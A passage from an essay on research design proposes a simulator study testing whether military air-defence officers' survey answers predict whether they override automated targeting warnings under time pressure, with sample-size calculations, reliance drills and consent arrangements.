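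Comparing existing groups does not easily settle whether survey answers predict action under time pressure. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of special operations forces (average age 38) with 126 university students (average age 19) on a task in which a human and an automated aid gave conflicting advice. Any difference between the groups could come from age, selection or years of service, and 29 people are too few to separate these causes.

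### A test with the same officers

To settle whether survey answers predict action under time pressure, researchers would first survey serving air-defence or missile-warning officers several weeks before a scheduled simulator session. The survey would describe specific situations, such as one in which the display labels a track hostile, the transponder is silent, a nearby ship reports a friendly jet, and 20 seconds remain. Each officer would estimate the chance that she would stop the shot and the chance that a typical colleague would. She would also rate her trust in the system and her confidence in her own judgment. The researchers could then see which question best predicted what the officers did in the simulator.

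The simulator would produce one of these situations without notice during an ordinary training session. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes this kind of exercise, in which an organisation plants mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether users catch them. In its military example, command-and-control operators have to detect and respond to hostile activity. The paper suggests a checklist as one remedy if many operators miss the same error.

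The officers would also need to face correct warnings that look doubtful, so that nobody could score well by rejecting every warning. The researchers would randomly assign both the weapon's mode and the time limit, perhaps 20 seconds for some officers and three minutes for others. This would separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the default action.

The study would have to be larger than most surveys of officers so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people:

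n = (2.8 ÷ atanh r)² + 3

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard transformation that makes the uncertainty in a correlation easier to calculate.

| Aim | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of 0.3 | About 85 |
| Detect a correlation of 0.15 | About 350 |
| Tell a correlation of 0.4 without time pressure from 0.2 with it | About 650, half in each condition |

Only the last aim answers the question about time pressure. If officers work in crews of four, and members of a crew share a fifth of the variation in behaviour, the researchers need 1.6 times as many officers, or about 1,040. A single school could not supply that many quickly, but several allied forces could do so over a few years by adding the faults to simulator sessions that officers already have to attend. Testing each officer once with a short deadline and once with a long one would reduce the number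 needed, though the first fault might make officers suspicious during the second test.

Testing each officer on only one fault gives a noisy measure of her general tendency to override, because even a careful officer can have a brief lapse. Suppose that the true correlation between an officer's survey answer and that tendency is 0.5, and that her behaviour on one fault correlates at 0.3 with her behaviour on another. Her answer would then correlate at about 0.27 with her behaviour on one fault, and at about 0.40 with her average over four. The 0.40 better reflects how well the answer predicts her general tendency, but a commander usually has to worry about a single real alarm, for which 0.27 is the better guide.

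The researchers would have to report the average error as well as the correlation between answers and actions. If 90% of officers said they would stop the shot and 50% did, the survey would be badly misleading even if it accurately predicted which officers were more likely to stop it. A commander could correct for a stable gap by discounting the answers. But if the gap grew from 10 points when officers had three minutes to decide to 40 points when they had 20 seconds, the same discount would not work for both.

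Officers would have to consent in general terms, without learning the date of the exercise or the nature of the fault. They would also need to be assured that the results would not affect their careers, since an officer who expected to be graded might reject every recommendation during the exercise but accept them all on a real watch. The simulator should have no connection to any live warning network, to avoid a repeat of the false alarm of November 1979.
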